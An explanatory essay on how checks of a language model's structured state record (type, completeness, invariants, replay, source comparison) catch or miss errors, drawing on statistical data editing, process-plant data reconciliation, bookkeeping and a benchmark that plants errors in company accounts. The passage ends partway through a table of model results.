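# Which reasoning errors a structured state record exposes and which it conceals

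## What a state record is and how it can be checked

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can work through a problem in ordinary prose, and it can also keep a state record, which is a table or a set of typed fields where it records the current state of the problem and updates it at each step. A model tracking goods through a chain of warehouses might write a table with one row per day and one column per warehouse. An agent, which is a model that issues commands to other software, might keep a list of files with a field showing whether each is locked.

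People who rely on a model's work like state records because ordinary programs can test them. A short script can check whether a column holds only whole numbers, whether a row is missing and whether the totals agree, while it is hard to write a program that judges whether a paragraph of reasoning is sound. These tests detect some reasoning errors, but others leave a consistent record with a wrong answer.

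A cell is one value in a record, identified by its row and its column or field name. The source is the text, document or table that the values are supposed to come from. The schema lists each field in the record, its type, its permitted values and whether it is required. An update rule turns one state into the next. *VeryTrace* (2026), a system that translates free-form reasoning into a small formal language, has one of the simplest versions of this structure. Its state is a set of variable names bound to typed values such as numbers, strings or lists, and a constraint is a function that returns true or false on a state.

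### From scratchpads to typed records

The practice began with scratchpads. In *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), models wrote out intermediate steps before giving an answer. When the task was to predict what a Python program returns, the scratchpad alternated between the line of code just executed and the current values of the local variables in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values. This scratchpad was already a state record, and it raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy on small synthetic programs from 20% to 41.5%. *Tab-CoT* (Jin and Lu, 2023) turned the steps into a table by ending the prompt with the header "step, subquestion, process, result", and the model filled in the rows. In both cases the model generated every value itself. *Chain-of-Table* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) moved part of that work to code. The model picks an operation (add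 a column, select rows, group, sort) and its arguments, a program executes it, and the model uses the resulting table in the next step. With Google's PaLM 2, this method answered 67.3% of the questions in WikiTQ, a set of questions about tables, correctly, compared with 60.4% for step-by-step prose.

Later systems have mostly made the record stricter and given more of the work to code. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a model to write each step as a named function with its inputs and outputs, which a program can then query. *TabTracer* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) runs machine checks before and after every table operation and keeps old versions of the table so it can return to one. In one of the paper's examples, Chain-of-Table went wrong by taking the month for the "date" and never grouping by month. In *SKILL.state*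 (2026), an agent writes its changes as JSON updates to a declared schema, and the surrounding software validates each update before applying it, then permanently discards the reasoning. If a wrong value passes validation, later steps have only that value to work from. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), the model writes only an encoded starting state and a list of typed edits, and a program computes every later state.

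### Why reason in a table

Nye and colleagues gave several reasons for having a model write out its intermediate state in a scratchpad. The model can spend more computation on a harder problem. It can look up earlier values in its own text instead of carrying them in its activations, the internal numbers the network computes for each token. Committing to concrete tokens at every step may keep small errors from building up, and people can read the scratchpad to see what went wrong. Jin and Lu add that a table has two dimensions, so a model filling a cell can draw on the rest of the row and on the column above. A table is also shorter than prose, taking 28 words against 140 in their opening example.

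Whether a state record improves the answers seems to depend on the model. With an OpenAI model trained on code, Jin and Lu's tables averaged 62.6% over six sets of arithmetic problems, compared with 49.5% for step-by-step prose. With a related model trained on text, prose did slightly better, averaging 60.4% to the tables' 58.6%. Those models date from 2022, but more recent evidence also gives reason for modest expectations. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small open models on a task in which they must not move locked files. Letting the models reason before each command cut rule violations from 49% to 6% in one and from 40% to 4% in the other. Giving them an accurate table of which files were locked cut violations per attempt only to 32% and 16%, and because the models also attempted more moves, violations per prompt did not fall. The models often moved a file that the table listed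 as locked.

So the better argument for a state record is probably that others can inspect it, and Leng and colleagues give analysis, not accuracy, as their main motive. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in their survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, that no system can validate or correct a process whose intermediate state it cannot access. They are equally clear that someone still has to test the state once it is visible.

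A state record is part of a model's output, not a view of its internal computation. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) asks models that read images to answer physics questions with a typed trace (initial state, transition, resulting state, answer). The paper treats the trace only as output that a program can audit and does not claim that the model computed its answer that way. The checks below likewise test only the record.

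### A week at three depots

Three depots, A, B and C, hold 120, 80 and 50 crates. On Monday A sends 30 crates to B. On Tuesday B sends a tenth of its current stock to C. On Wednesday C ships 15 crates to customers. A correct record looks like this.

| | A | B | C | Shipped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 120 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 250 |
| Monday | 90 | 110 | 50 | 0 | 250 |
| Tuesday | 90 | 99 | 61 | 0 | 250 |
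| Wednesday | 90 | 99 | 46 | 15 | 250 |

The total is included for the reader; the model writes only the other four columns. The most useful check on this record depends on the "shipped" column. Without it, the total would drop to 235 on Wednesday, and a program without a record of the shipment could not distinguish the drop from a mistake. The design of the record therefore partly determines which checks are possible later.

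### Five checks, in order of what they need

Statistical offices faced the same problem long before language models existed, and they order their tests by how much information each requires. *Validation levels* (Morente-Oria, 2025), a page on a European Commission site for statisticians, starts with file format and missing data, followed by sums within one data set (total inhabitants equals men plus women), comparison with earlier periods, and comparison between sources, such as country A's declared exports to B against B's declared imports from A. *Data Validation* (van der Loo and de Jonge, 2020), from Statistics Netherlands, formally derives a similar ordering. It classifies each rule by whether it needs one or several types of object, times of measurement, objects and variables. A rule's level rises with the number of these categories in which it needs more than one.

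For state records five kinds of check are enough.

A type and range check compares one cell at a time with the schema. In the depot record, every cell must hold a non-negative whole number.

A completeness check tests whether every required field and every expected row is present. It requires a list of what should be there, which the record itself cannot supply. Van der Loo and de Jonge define a data set as a function that assigns one value to each key in a fixed set (here a key would be a pair such as "C, Tuesday"). They point out that this definition assumes the set of keys is complete, so somebody has to draw up that set beforehand.

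An invariant is a relation that must hold in every correct state. Write *a*, *b*, *c* and *h* for the four columns and *t* for the day. Then

*a*ₜ + *b*ₜ + *c*ₜ + *h*ₜ = *a*₀ + *b*₀ + *c*₀ + *h*₀ for every *t*,

because moving *m* crates takes *m* from one column and adds *m* to another. The equation holds for any *m* whatever, which is convenient for the programmer and, as will appear, also the weakness of the check. The check reads several cells at once, from at least two rows.

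Replay needs a log of events as well as the rows. A program starts from the recorded opening state, applies the recorded events in order, and compares the result with the rows the model wrote. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* uses the same operation to generate the later states, so there are no model-written versions to compare them with. This prevents arithmetic slips in later rows and carries unchanged values over automatically, but it also makes the invariant useless as a check. Van der Loo and de Jonge count something as a validation rule only if at least one possible data set fails it. If code makes every transfer by subtracting and adding the same number, no row can fail the sum, so the fact that the record balances is no evidence about the model.

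Type and range, completeness, invariants and replay are all internal checks, which use only the record and some fixed rules. A source check compares the record with the source or with a second, separate reading of it. Bourigault's verifier does both. It tests whether the stated acceleration points the same way as the stated net force, which needs only the trace, and it tests whether the stated objects and quantities match a reference description of the scene. A source check takes the most work, because a person or program has to read the source again and can misread it again.

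In *Definitions*, Morente-Oria (2025) writes that official statistics that fail validation are certain to be wrong, but those that pass may still be wrong. Failure is conclusive only for what statisticians call hard rules, those that logic or arithmetic imposes. Breaking a soft rule, such as "stock should be within 10% of last week's", only makes a value suspicious.

### Seven errors

An error is exposed if it makes at least one of the internal checks in use fail, and concealed if they all pass. Suppose a program runs three checks on the depot record, leaving out replay for now. The type and range check requires every cell to hold a whole number of zero or more. The completeness check requires a row for the opening state and for each of the three days, with all four fields in every row. The invariant check requires every row to have the same total as the opening row.

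Suppose the model writes B as 100 on Monday instead of 110. The row then sums to 240 and the invariant fails. If the model continues from the wrong figure, a tenth of B is 10, and Tuesday's row (90, 90, 60, 0) and Wednesday's (90, 90, 45, 15) also sum to 240. A program that compares each row with the one before it would therefore report a break only on Monday, where the slip occurred.

If the model writes "about 99" for B on Tuesday, the type check fails even though the quantity is correct. Checks on form do reject some harmless deviations. Nye and colleagues had this problem when a model that was shown only a few examples kept putting the final value under the variable name "v0" instead of "output". Its accuracy was roughly zero under strict scoring, so they changed the scoring to look at v0.

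If C is missing from Tuesday's row, the completeness check fails. The invariant's result depends on how the programmer handles missing values. A script that treats the gap as zero gets 189 and fails the row. One that follows van der Loo and de Jonge's suggestion returns "not available". If the surrounding software counts only outright failures, it will then miss the gap unless completeness has its own test.

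If the model swaps two digits and copies A's opening stock as 210, the rows become 210/80/50/0, 180/110/50/0, 180/99/61/0 and 180/99/46/15. Every cell is present and holds a whole number, every transfer is correct, and every row sums to 340. All three checks therefore pass, even though the record contains a miscopied value, a cell that differs from the source. Cai and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which later steps tend to stay coherent with one another after an early mistake while reinforcing it. The invariant in a state record measures that coherence.

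In a variant of the example that shows a fabricated value, the source gives stocks for A and B but no figure for C. The model writes 50 anyway, perhaps because there is a column to fill. All three checks pass, as they would for any whole number from 4 upwards. A smaller number would fail the range check, because Wednesday's shipment would take C's stock below zero.

The invariant check also misses a wrong update rule. Suppose that on Tuesday the model moves 8 crates, a tenth of B's opening stock, when the source calls for 11, a tenth of B's current stock. Tuesday's row reads 90/102/58/0 and Wednesday's reads 90/102/43/15. Both sum to 250 because the total stays the same however many crates move.

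Last, the model may leave out Monday's transfer. Monday's row then repeats the opening stocks, Tuesday's transfer is a tenth of 80, and the week ends at 120/72/43/15. The figures for all three depots are wrong, but the total is 250 on every line.

### A missing depot and a missing transfer

Using the schema alone, a checker can detect that C is missing from Tuesday's row, but not that Monday's transfer is missing. The schema declares C as an entity, so its absence leaves an identifiable gap. The transfer is an event, and no schema lists the events that should have happened. Only the source has that information, so a record without the transfer still passes the check.

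The contrast depends on someone other than the model writing the schema. A fourth depot, D, might neither send nor receive anything all week. If the model chooses its own columns and forgets D, no blank entry reveals the omission, and the totals still agree with one another.

A dictionary entry on *batch control* describes two old data-processing methods for detecting lost records. One is to number the records in a batch consecutively, so that a gap in the sequence reveals a loss. The other is to use a control total, a count of records or a sum over some field, which staff establish separately and later compare with the batch. If the depots' transfer slips were numbered and the model had to copy the numbers into its log, a log that began with slip 2 would show that Monday's entry was missing. A note in the source that there were three movements that week would also reveal the omission. Neither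 method would reveal a wrong amount on a slip that is present.

### "Exposed" by which checks?

Whether the record exposes one of these errors also depends on which totals and rules a program can check it against. If the source also states that the depots hold 250 crates in all, the miscopied 210 fails because the rows then sum to 340. A rule that A has room for 150 crates would also catch it, by checking a single cell. With the stated total, the 50 crates at C are no longer a fabrication, since subtracting the known 120 and 80 from 250 gives 50, and any other number would fail. But the wrong tenth and the missing transfer both leave 250 crates in the record, so they still pass. Conversely, without the invariant, B's 100 on Monday would count as concealed.

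Whether replay exposes an error depends on how the model logs the event. If Tuesday's entry reads "move 8 crates from B to C", the program moves 8 crates and its row matches the model's. If the entry reads "move a tenth of B's current stock", the program moves 11 and the rows differ. If the model has misunderstood the instruction and logs "a tenth of B's opening stock", the rows match again despite the error. Cai and colleagues likewise point out that when a model writes a wrong program, an interpreter faithfully executes it. What further checks can and cannot detect is partly a mathematical question (see "Which errors a check can detect in principle").

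In the table below, "fails" means that the check exposes the error. The verdict column covers the checks for type and range, completeness and the constant total, but not replay. The last column rests on a generous assumption, that someone builds a second record from the source without mistakes.

| Error | Type and range | Completeness | Constant total | Verdict | Replay | Source check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
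| B written as 100 on Monday | passes | passes | fails (240) | exposed | fails | fails |
| "About 99" for B on Tuesday | fails | passes | no total | exposed | fails | fails |
| C missing from Tuesday's row | passes | fails | no total, or fails (189) | exposed | fails | fails |
| A's opening stock copied as 210 | passes | passes | passes (340 in every row) | concealed | passes | fails |
| C's opening stock filled in, source silent | passes | passes | passes | concealed | passes | fails |
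| A tenth of B's opening stock moved (8, not 11) | passes | passes | passes (250) | concealed | fails only if the log has "a tenth of current stock" | fails |
| Monday's transfer left out | passes | passes | passes (250) | concealed | passes | fails |

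## Which errors a check can detect in principle

The depot record conceals four errors: a miscopied number, an invented number, a wrong rule and a missing event. All four go undetected for the same reason, which limits every internal check.

### The set of accepted records

When a model writes a record that is wrong for its source, internal checks expose the error if the record fails at least one of them and conceal it if the record passes them all. The size of the error does not matter. In the depot record, a figure for B that is off by 10 fails, while a figure for A that is off by 90 passes.

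It follows that no internal check can separate two records in *K*, even if only one of them matches the source. Suppose two documents differ only in A's opening stock, which is 120 in the first and 210 in the second. A model that miscopies the 120 as 210 writes the same record, cell for cell, as a careful model working from the second document. A check that has only the record gets identical input in both cases, so it either rejects the careful model's correct work or misses the other model's mistake. This is true however the check works, even if it is a second language model judging the record without seeing the source. If that judge's answers vary from run to run, it will flag both records equally often.

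A check that never rejects correct work must accept every record that would be correct for some possible source. A stricter check can catch more errors, but it will sometimes reject correct work. Ferguson, of the US Department of Agriculture, gives an example in the United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994), a handbook for statistical offices. The department tests weekly slaughter weights for values that change too little, since someone may have carried an old figure forward. The number of hogs may hold steady, but their total weight should vary measurably. This is a soft rule, since a slaughterhouse whose weight really did stay the same would break it. A similar test might catch a model that repeats the previous row instead of updating it, but it would also flag some rows that were correctly left unchanged.

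### Linear rules

Most invariants in stock records and ledgers are linear equations, and for these the undetectable errors have an exact description. Write the record as a list *x* of *n* numbers and the rules as a system *Ax* = *b*. Each row of the matrix *A* holds the coefficients of one rule, and *b* holds the values that the rules require. If the model writes *x* + *e* instead of the correct *x*, then

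*A*(*x* + *e*) = *Ax* + *Ae* = *b* + *Ae*,

and this equals *b* exactly when *Ae* = 0. So an error *e* passes if and only if *Ae* = 0.

If two errors pass, so do their sum and any multiple of either, so the undetectable errors form a space. This space has *n* − *r* dimensions by a standard theorem of linear algebra, where *r* is the number of independent equations, those that do not follow from the others. Roughly speaking, there are *n* − *r* separate ways to be wrong and still pass. Narasimhan and Bhatt (2015), in *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective*, arrive at the same number for the flows in a chemical plant, where *m* balance equations on *n* flows let the true state vary in *n* − *m* dimensions. The two counts must agree because an undetectable error is the difference between two states that both satisfy the rules.

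If a row of the depot record must total 250, its four cells have to satisfy one equation, so the errors that leave the total unchanged form a three-dimensional space. Each is a combination of three basic errors, which wrongly move crates between A and B, between B and C, and between C and the "shipped" column. The wrong tenth on Tuesday is an error of (0, 3, −3, 0), because B ends up with 3 crates too many and C with 3 too few. The missing transfer puts an error of (30, −30, 0, 0) into Monday's row. The check detects neither error, because each sums to zero.

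The record has 16 cells. The constant-total check compares the total of each of the three later rows with that of the opening row. This gives three equations and leaves a 13-dimensional space of errors that the check cannot detect. The miscopied 210 is one of these errors, because it adds 90 to column A in all four rows and so raises every total equally. If the source also states a total of 250, the check can compare the opening row with that figure. This fourth equation reduces the space to 12 dimensions, three per row, and the check detects the miscopied 210.

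The constant total is a stronger check than these dimension counts may suggest. If each cell in a row can hold any whole number from 0 to 250, there are about 4 billion possible rows, and only 2,667,126 of them sum to 250. A row of random numbers would pass about once in 1,500 tries. But a model's mistakes are not random. If it misreads the opening stock and then does the arithmetic correctly, the total stays constant.

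### What replay leaves open

Replay uses many more equations. If the program has the events right, it requires

Monday: *a*₁ = *a*₀ − 30, *b*₁ = *b*₀ + 30, *c*₁ = *c*₀, *h*₁ = *h*₀

Tuesday: *a*₂ = *a*₁, *b*₂ = 0.9*b*₁, *c*₂ = *c*₁ + 0.1*b*₁, *h*₂ = *h*₁

Wednesday: *a*₃ = *a*₂, *b*₃ = *b*₂, *c*₃ = *c*₂ − 15, *h*₃ = *h*₂ + 15.

Each of the 12 equations introduces a new cell on its left, so they are all independent and leave 16 − 12 = 4 dimensions, which are the four opening values. Also checking that the total stays constant would not reduce this number, because the equations already imply a constant total. Adding Monday's four equations shows that Monday's total equals the opening total, and the same goes for the other days.

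Suppose the model copies B's opening stock as 90 instead of 80. The rows become 120/90/50/0, 90/120/50/0, 90/108/62/0 and 90/108/47/15, and replay passes them all. If it copies the stock as 83, B holds 113 on Monday and a tenth of that is 11.3 crates, which breaks the whole-number rule. If the model rounds to 11, replay fails the row instead. The checks together therefore catch any misreading that changes B's last digit, but this is an accident of the arithmetic and does not extend to A or C.

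The calculation so far took the events as given, but the model usually copies those from the source too. If the log holds three amounts (30, 11 and 15), 12 equations constrain 19 cells, which leaves seven dimensions free. The missing transfer is then an error in the first log entry, which is 0 instead of 30, and the rows match that entry.

If the model also decides which depot sends and which receives, each day's entry can produce any set of changes that sum to zero, counting returns from customers as possible moves. Specifying those changes takes three numbers a day. The four opening values and nine log numbers give 13 dimensions, the same number that a constant total leaves free in the table, because any table of rows with a constant total has some log that makes replay pass. Replay still exposes rows that disagree with the log, so it is useful against arithmetic slips. "Ledgers that models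 must balance" covers how often it catches them in practice. But if the model misreads an event and carries the mistake through both log and rows, replay detects nothing that checking the total would miss.

| Rules in use | Cells | Independent equations | Dimensions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every later row has the opening total | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| The same, and the source states 250 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
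| Replay, with the events given | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Replay, with three amounts that the model copied | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Replay, with a log that the model wrote freely | 25 | 12 | 13 |

If the log gives Tuesday's event as a fraction *q* instead of an amount, the rule becomes *b*₂ = (1 − *q*)*b*₁, which is no longer linear because it multiplies two cells together. *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) describes the same problem for a stream that splits between two pipes in an unknown proportion. With a nonlinear rule, the condition *Ae* = 0 holds only approximately, for small errors. The count remains seven, because four opening values and three log entries still determine every other cell.

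Whether replay catches a wrong update rule depends on where the rule in the replay program came from. A row passes whenever the program's rule and the model's rule give the same result on that row's state. If a programmer who has read the source writes the rule as a tenth of B's current stock, the model's rule, a tenth of the opening stock, fails on Tuesday. If the model wrote the program, the two rules are the same and replay passes on every possible state.

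Even a check with an independent rule compares only results. If Monday's 30 crates had gone from A to C, B would still hold 80 on Tuesday and both rules would move 8. The record would be correct by luck, and the misunderstanding would go unnoticed until some later week. The programmer can also be the one who misread, and replay then fails a correct row. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1985) argue in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* that all failure detection relies on relations among the measured quantities, including relations over time, and can be only as reliable as those relations.

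### Finding the wrong cell

If Monday's row sums to 240 instead of 250, something in it is wrong, but the total doesn't show which cell. Raising A to 100, B to 110, C to 60 or "shipped" to 10 would each restore the sum. If a program tries to repair the record by raising A, the row becomes 100/100/50/0, which passes the check but has two wrong cells instead of one.

Fellegi and Holt set out the standard approach to this problem in 1976, in an article on survey data that the United Nations handbook reprints. They note that a check generally shows which rules a record has broken but not which fields are wrong. They propose changing the fewest fields needed to make the record satisfy every rule. This keeps as much of the original data as possible and, they argue, is also more likely to identify the wrong fields if errors are rare.

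One of their examples is a person recorded as under 15, married, and the spouse of the head of the household. The rules are that nobody under 15 has ever married and that only someone currently married can be a spouse. The record breaks only the first rule, but changing the marital status alone can't repair it, because every status except "single" breaks the first rule and "single" breaks the second. Together, the two rules imply a third, that nobody under 15 is a spouse, and the record breaks this as well. Age is the only field in both broken rules, so the smallest repair is to change the age.

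Fellegi and Holt prove that this works in general. Once a program has derived all the essentially new implied rules, it can take any set of fields that includes at least one from each broken rule and find values for them that satisfy every rule. The implied rules are needed only for choosing which fields to repair, because the original rules are enough to separate the records that pass from those that fail.

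But a repair that satisfies every rule can still be wrong. Suppose the person is really a 12-year-old son whose record wrongly lists him as married and as the husband of the household head. The smallest repair changes his age, the only one of the three fields that was correct, so the record then describes an adult husband.

The same thing can happen in a depot record. Suppose the model copies A's opening stock correctly as 120 but then uses 210 when it computes Monday. Column A reads 120, 180, 180, 180, and the row totals are 250, 340, 340, 340. Both the constant total and replay detect the inconsistency. The correct repair changes the three 180s to 90, but the smallest repair changes only the opening 120, to 210. That overwrites the only correct figure in the column. Every check then passes, and nothing in the record shows that it once held the right number. Software that returns a failed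 record to the model with a request to fix it runs a similar risk, because the request doesn't specify which cells to change.

In a simulation reported in the United Nations volume, Garcia Rubio and Peirats Cuesta of Spain's National Statistical Institute tested the Fellegi-Holt method. They planted errors in a file of 81,360 survey records and had the program repair them. In one variable with strong ties to others, the program made 6,495 changes for 6,504 planted errors, and data quality improved. In another, which the rules connected with only one or two other variables, it made 1,832 changes for 6,620 errors, and quality did not improve. The researchers explain that the smallest change may alter either the erroneous variable or a correct one. The counts do not show how many changes were made to the right cell, but they suggest that the method depends heavily on how closely the rules connect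 the variables.

*A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* (2016) reports that most automatic editing in official statistics still builds on the 1976 article, and proposes counting edit operations instead of fields. If lowering a run of cells by the same amount counted as one operation, the true repair of column A would take as many operations as the false one. A tie is better than selecting the false repair, though the record still could not show which repair was correct. Fellegi and Holt recommend going back to the questionnaire or the respondent where feasible, which for a state record means going back to the source.

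### Redundant measurements in process plants

Chemical engineers have worked on this problem since the 1950s under the name of data reconciliation. A plant has meters on its pipes, and in steady operation as much material must leave each junction as enters it. The readings never quite satisfy these balances, so engineers look for the smallest adjustment that does, giving more weight to the more precise meters. For readings *y*, balances *Ax* = 0 and a matrix Σ that describes the precision of the meters, Narasimhan and Bhatt give the adjusted flows as

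*x̂* = *y* − Σ*A*ᵀ(*A*Σ*A*ᵀ)⁻¹*Ay*.

The correction depends on the readings only through *Ay*, the amounts by which they violate the balance equations. An error *e* with *Ae* = 0 leaves *Ay*, and therefore the correction, unchanged, so the adjusted flows are wrong by exactly *e*.

The worked example has six flows and four balances. Stream 1 enters the plant and joins a recycled stream 2. The mixture flows on as stream 3 and then stream 4, and divides into stream 5, which leaves, and stream 6, which returns as stream 2. Six flows minus four balances leaves two independent patterns of undetectable error. One adds the same amount to streams 1, 3, 4 and 5, and the other adds the same amount to streams 2, 3, 4 and 6. Any error that goes undetected by all four balances must therefore affect at least four meters by matching amounts. Such an error would be very unlikely, because meters mostly fail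 separately.

In a state record, a single slip such as the miscopied 210 is enough to throw four cells off by matching amounts, because the model derives each row from the one before. This is the main reason for caution in applying the engineers' results to models. By their definition, A's opening stock is redundant under replay, since anyone can recover it by adding 30 to Monday's figure. But the recovered figure would again be 210, so this redundancy provides no second observation of the stock.

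Plants also have measurements with no redundancy, even in theory. Albuquerque and Biegler (1996), in *Data reconciliation and gross-error detection for dynamic systems*, call a measured quantity non-redundant if it can be estimated only from its own measurement. When Narasimhan and Bhatt keep only the meters on streams 1, 2 and 5, the only usable balance is that stream 1 equals stream 5. Reconciliation still improves the estimates for both of those streams, cutting the error in stream 5 from 5.85 to 2.79 on the paper's scale. The error in stream 2 stays at 2.575, whereas reconciliation with all six meters reduced it to 1.67. The estimate for stream 6, which has no meter and must equal stream 2, has the same error.

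Seager (1996) concludes in *Extensions to the Data Reconciliation Procedure* that gross errors, such as those from a broken or badly calibrated instrument, can go undetected in non-redundant measurements. The number of meters is therefore a poor guide to how well a plant's measurements can be checked. Seager found several non-redundant measurements at a refinery, and a search program then found an arrangement with fewer meters in which every measurement was redundant. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) likewise treats redundancy as a requirement of all gross error detection methods. In a state record, errors can go undetected in the same way in any field that no rule uses, such as a driver's name or a free-text reason for a transfer.

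The engineers also distinguish detecting an error from locating it. Tamhane and Mah take a unit with two streams in and two out and compute a test value for each meter. If the only rule is that total input equals total output, all four meters get 0.625, and the four values would be equal whatever the readings were. Adding a balance for each of three chemical components separates them. Streams 2 and 3 then score 2.73 and 2.62 in absolute value, above the threshold of 2.49, while streams 1 and 4 score 1.08 and 0.13. In general, two measurements are indistinguishable when their columns in the matrix of balances are multiples of each other. Every column in the depot total is a 1, so any of the four cells could account for the missing 10 crates.

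A range check can sometimes help identify a faulty reading when the balances cannot. In one model of an ammonia plant, two hydrogen readings get the same suspicious score of 3.92. Dropping either one lowers the overall test statistic from 15.78 to 0.29, so the balances give no reason to prefer one to the other. But if the engineer drops the reading on the recycled stream, the reconciled hydrogen flow is negative in five streams. Dropping the feed reading gives sensible values throughout, so the feed reading is probably the faulty one.

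Land surveying has the same limit. Prószyński (2000), in *On the space of imperceptible observational errors in linear Gauss-Markov models*, analyses the space of gross errors that least-squares estimation can never detect. Prószyński (2008) refers to models in which a gross error can be detected but, because of the model's structure, cannot be identified.

Bookkeepers have had a version of this problem for centuries. A trial balance, which Luca Pacioli described in essence in 1494, compares total debit balances with total credit balances. Textbooks list six kinds of error that it does not reveal. A bookkeeper may enter the wrong amount on both sides, omit a transaction, swap the debit and the credit, use the wrong account of the right type (postage instead of fuel), or use an account of the wrong type (stock instead of fuel). The sixth kind is a pair of unrelated mistakes that cancel by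 coincidence. The first five pass without any coincidence because each transaction, right or wrong, adds the same amount to both sides and leaves the difference between the totals unchanged. Several have direct counterparts at the depots, such as a wrong number of crates, a missing transfer, or a transfer recorded from B to A that should have gone from A to B.

### Would enough invariants catch everything?

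The argument so far only counts the equations in a few small examples. Algebraically, a designer could keep adding invariants until the check detects every error. With *n* independent equations on *n* cells, *Ae* = 0 only when *e* = 0, so every error fails the check.

The difficulty is finding the equations, since an invariant has to hold whatever the source contains. A source about the three depots can set three opening stocks and three amounts to move, so rules that never reject correct work must allow every choice of those six numbers. No set of such rules can reduce the number of free values below six. Once the rules reach that limit, any new invariant either follows from the existing ones, as the constant total follows from replay, or rejects some correct records.

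To detect more errors, a rule has to include a fact about this particular source, such as its total of 250 crates. If the model calculates that total from its own opening row, this adds one equation but also one cell, so *n* − *r* stays the same. A model that has misread an entry as 210 will then report a total of 340, which agrees with its misread row. If someone else supplies the total, this adds an equation but no cell that the model could get wrong, so *n* − *r* falls by one.

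Many cases lie in between. The source may print the total in a separate sentence, and the model may copy it from there. This again adds a cell and an equation, because the model could misread the total too. But if the model has misread the stock, the check now passes only if it also makes a matching mistake in the total, reading 250 as 340. If the model misreads the stock with probability *p*, and the total is then wrong in the matching way with probability *q*, the error occurs and escapes detection with probability *pq*. The value of *q* is close to 1 if the model computed the total from its own row, and probably small if it copied the total separately, though the record alone doesn't show how small. Data-entry offices rely on the same reasoning when they have staff key a questionnaire twice and compare the copies, a practice that Ferguson describes in the United Nations handbook. This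 catches typing slips well, but it would catch little if the second typist worked from the first typist's copy.

Rules about the world, such as the 150-crate limit at A, seem to be an exception, since a check can apply them without rereading the source. That limit excludes only about 6% of the rows that sum to 250, but the miscopied row is among them. The limit is useful because it comes from a measurement of the warehouse, which doesn't depend on how the model read the document. But it catches only misreadings that exceed it. If the model had copied the 120 as 102, the record would satisfy the capacity rule, the constant total and replay, and only a total or a second reading from outside the record would expose the error.

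## Experiments that plant errors in tables

The algebra above shows which errors must pass a given set of rules, but not how often a real checker catches the others. Researchers can measure that by planting errors. They make a known change to a cell in a correct table, give the table to a program or a language model, and count how often it detects the error.

Evaluating a checker requires both its recall, which is the share of altered tables that it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of correct tables that it flags. A checker that flags every table has perfect recall but can't distinguish altered tables from correct ones.

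### Company accounts with one wrong figure

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) builds a test of this kind from annual reports that 43 large American companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each company supplies a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement, with 37 lines for the current year on average. Many equations connect these lines. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and net income on the income statement must match the first figure on the cash flow statement.

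Each altered set of statements has exactly one wrong figure, from one of four categories. An arithmetic error changes a line or subtotal so that the parts no longer add up to the total. A cross-statement error changes a figure so that it no longer agrees with another statement. A year-over-year error changes one period's figure so that it no longer fits the comparison with the other period. A magnitude error changes any visible figure by a large or small amount, to test whether large changes are easier to find.

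The first three categories contain seven kinds of error, and Panda planted each at six sizes, from 0.5% to 20% of the original figure, up or down at random. With four magnitude errors and one clean version, that would make 47 versions per company, or 2,021 in all. Some companies lacked a figure that an error required, which left 1,985 versions, 43 clean and 1,942 with an error.

In 119 of the 1,942 cases, the altered figure belongs to a line that the printed statements omit. The text is identical to the clean version, so no reader could find the error. Panda relabels these cases "not enough information" and excludes them when scoring language models. Similarly, a state record that omits a field also omits any sign that the field is wrong.

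### Fifteen rules, then thirty

Panda first tried an ordinary program with 15 rules, all of which hold exactly in the clean statements. With a tolerance of 0.01%, it raised no false alarms and caught 1,026 of the 1,942 errors, a recall of 52.8%. It caught all 738 cross-statement errors, but only 32.0% of the magnitude errors, 31.0% of the arithmetic errors and 14.2% of the year-over-year errors. The program caught changes of under 1% about as often as changes of over 20%, because any change to a figure breaks a rule that covers it, so the program missed only errors in figures that no rule covered.

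The program misses two thirds of the arithmetic errors because the statements are abridged. Cisco's lists cash, receivables and inventory worth $18.2 billion, under a total for current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion is in lines that the statement doesn't show. The visible parts don't add up to the total even when every figure is right, so if someone raises the inventory by 20%, checking the sum doesn't reveal the error. The same check would expose it in the full filing.

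Panda then extended the program to 30 rules, including some that ignore the missing lines. One of these equates capital expenditure with all cash used for investing, and it can be off by more than 1,000% on clean statements. Recall and the false alarm rate both rose to 100%, which means the program flagged every statement and could not distinguish those with errors from those without.

When the 15 rules caught an error, the program identified the right field only 62.6% of the time, because an equation that doesn't hold doesn't show which of its figures is wrong.

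### Language models with a checklist

To test language models, Panda used a smaller set of 105 statements, 43 clean and 62 with a visible error. Panda gave each model a checklist of sums and links, and told it to ignore differences of one unit in the last printed digit. Fourteen model runs, made between March and May 2026, were complete. Panda excluded a fifteenth, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, after 40 of its 108 calls failed.

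The table gives the percentage of statements that each checker flagged. The last row covers MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, two newer Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and three newer GPT models (5.2, 5.4 and 5.5).

| Checker | Clean (43) | Arithmetic errors (16) | Cross-statement errors (24) | All errors (62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with 15 rules | 0 | 12.5 | 100 | 51.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
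| Gemma 3 27B | 20.9 | 25.0 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.2 | 43.8 | 87.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 74.4 | 75.0 | 100 | 93.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.7 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
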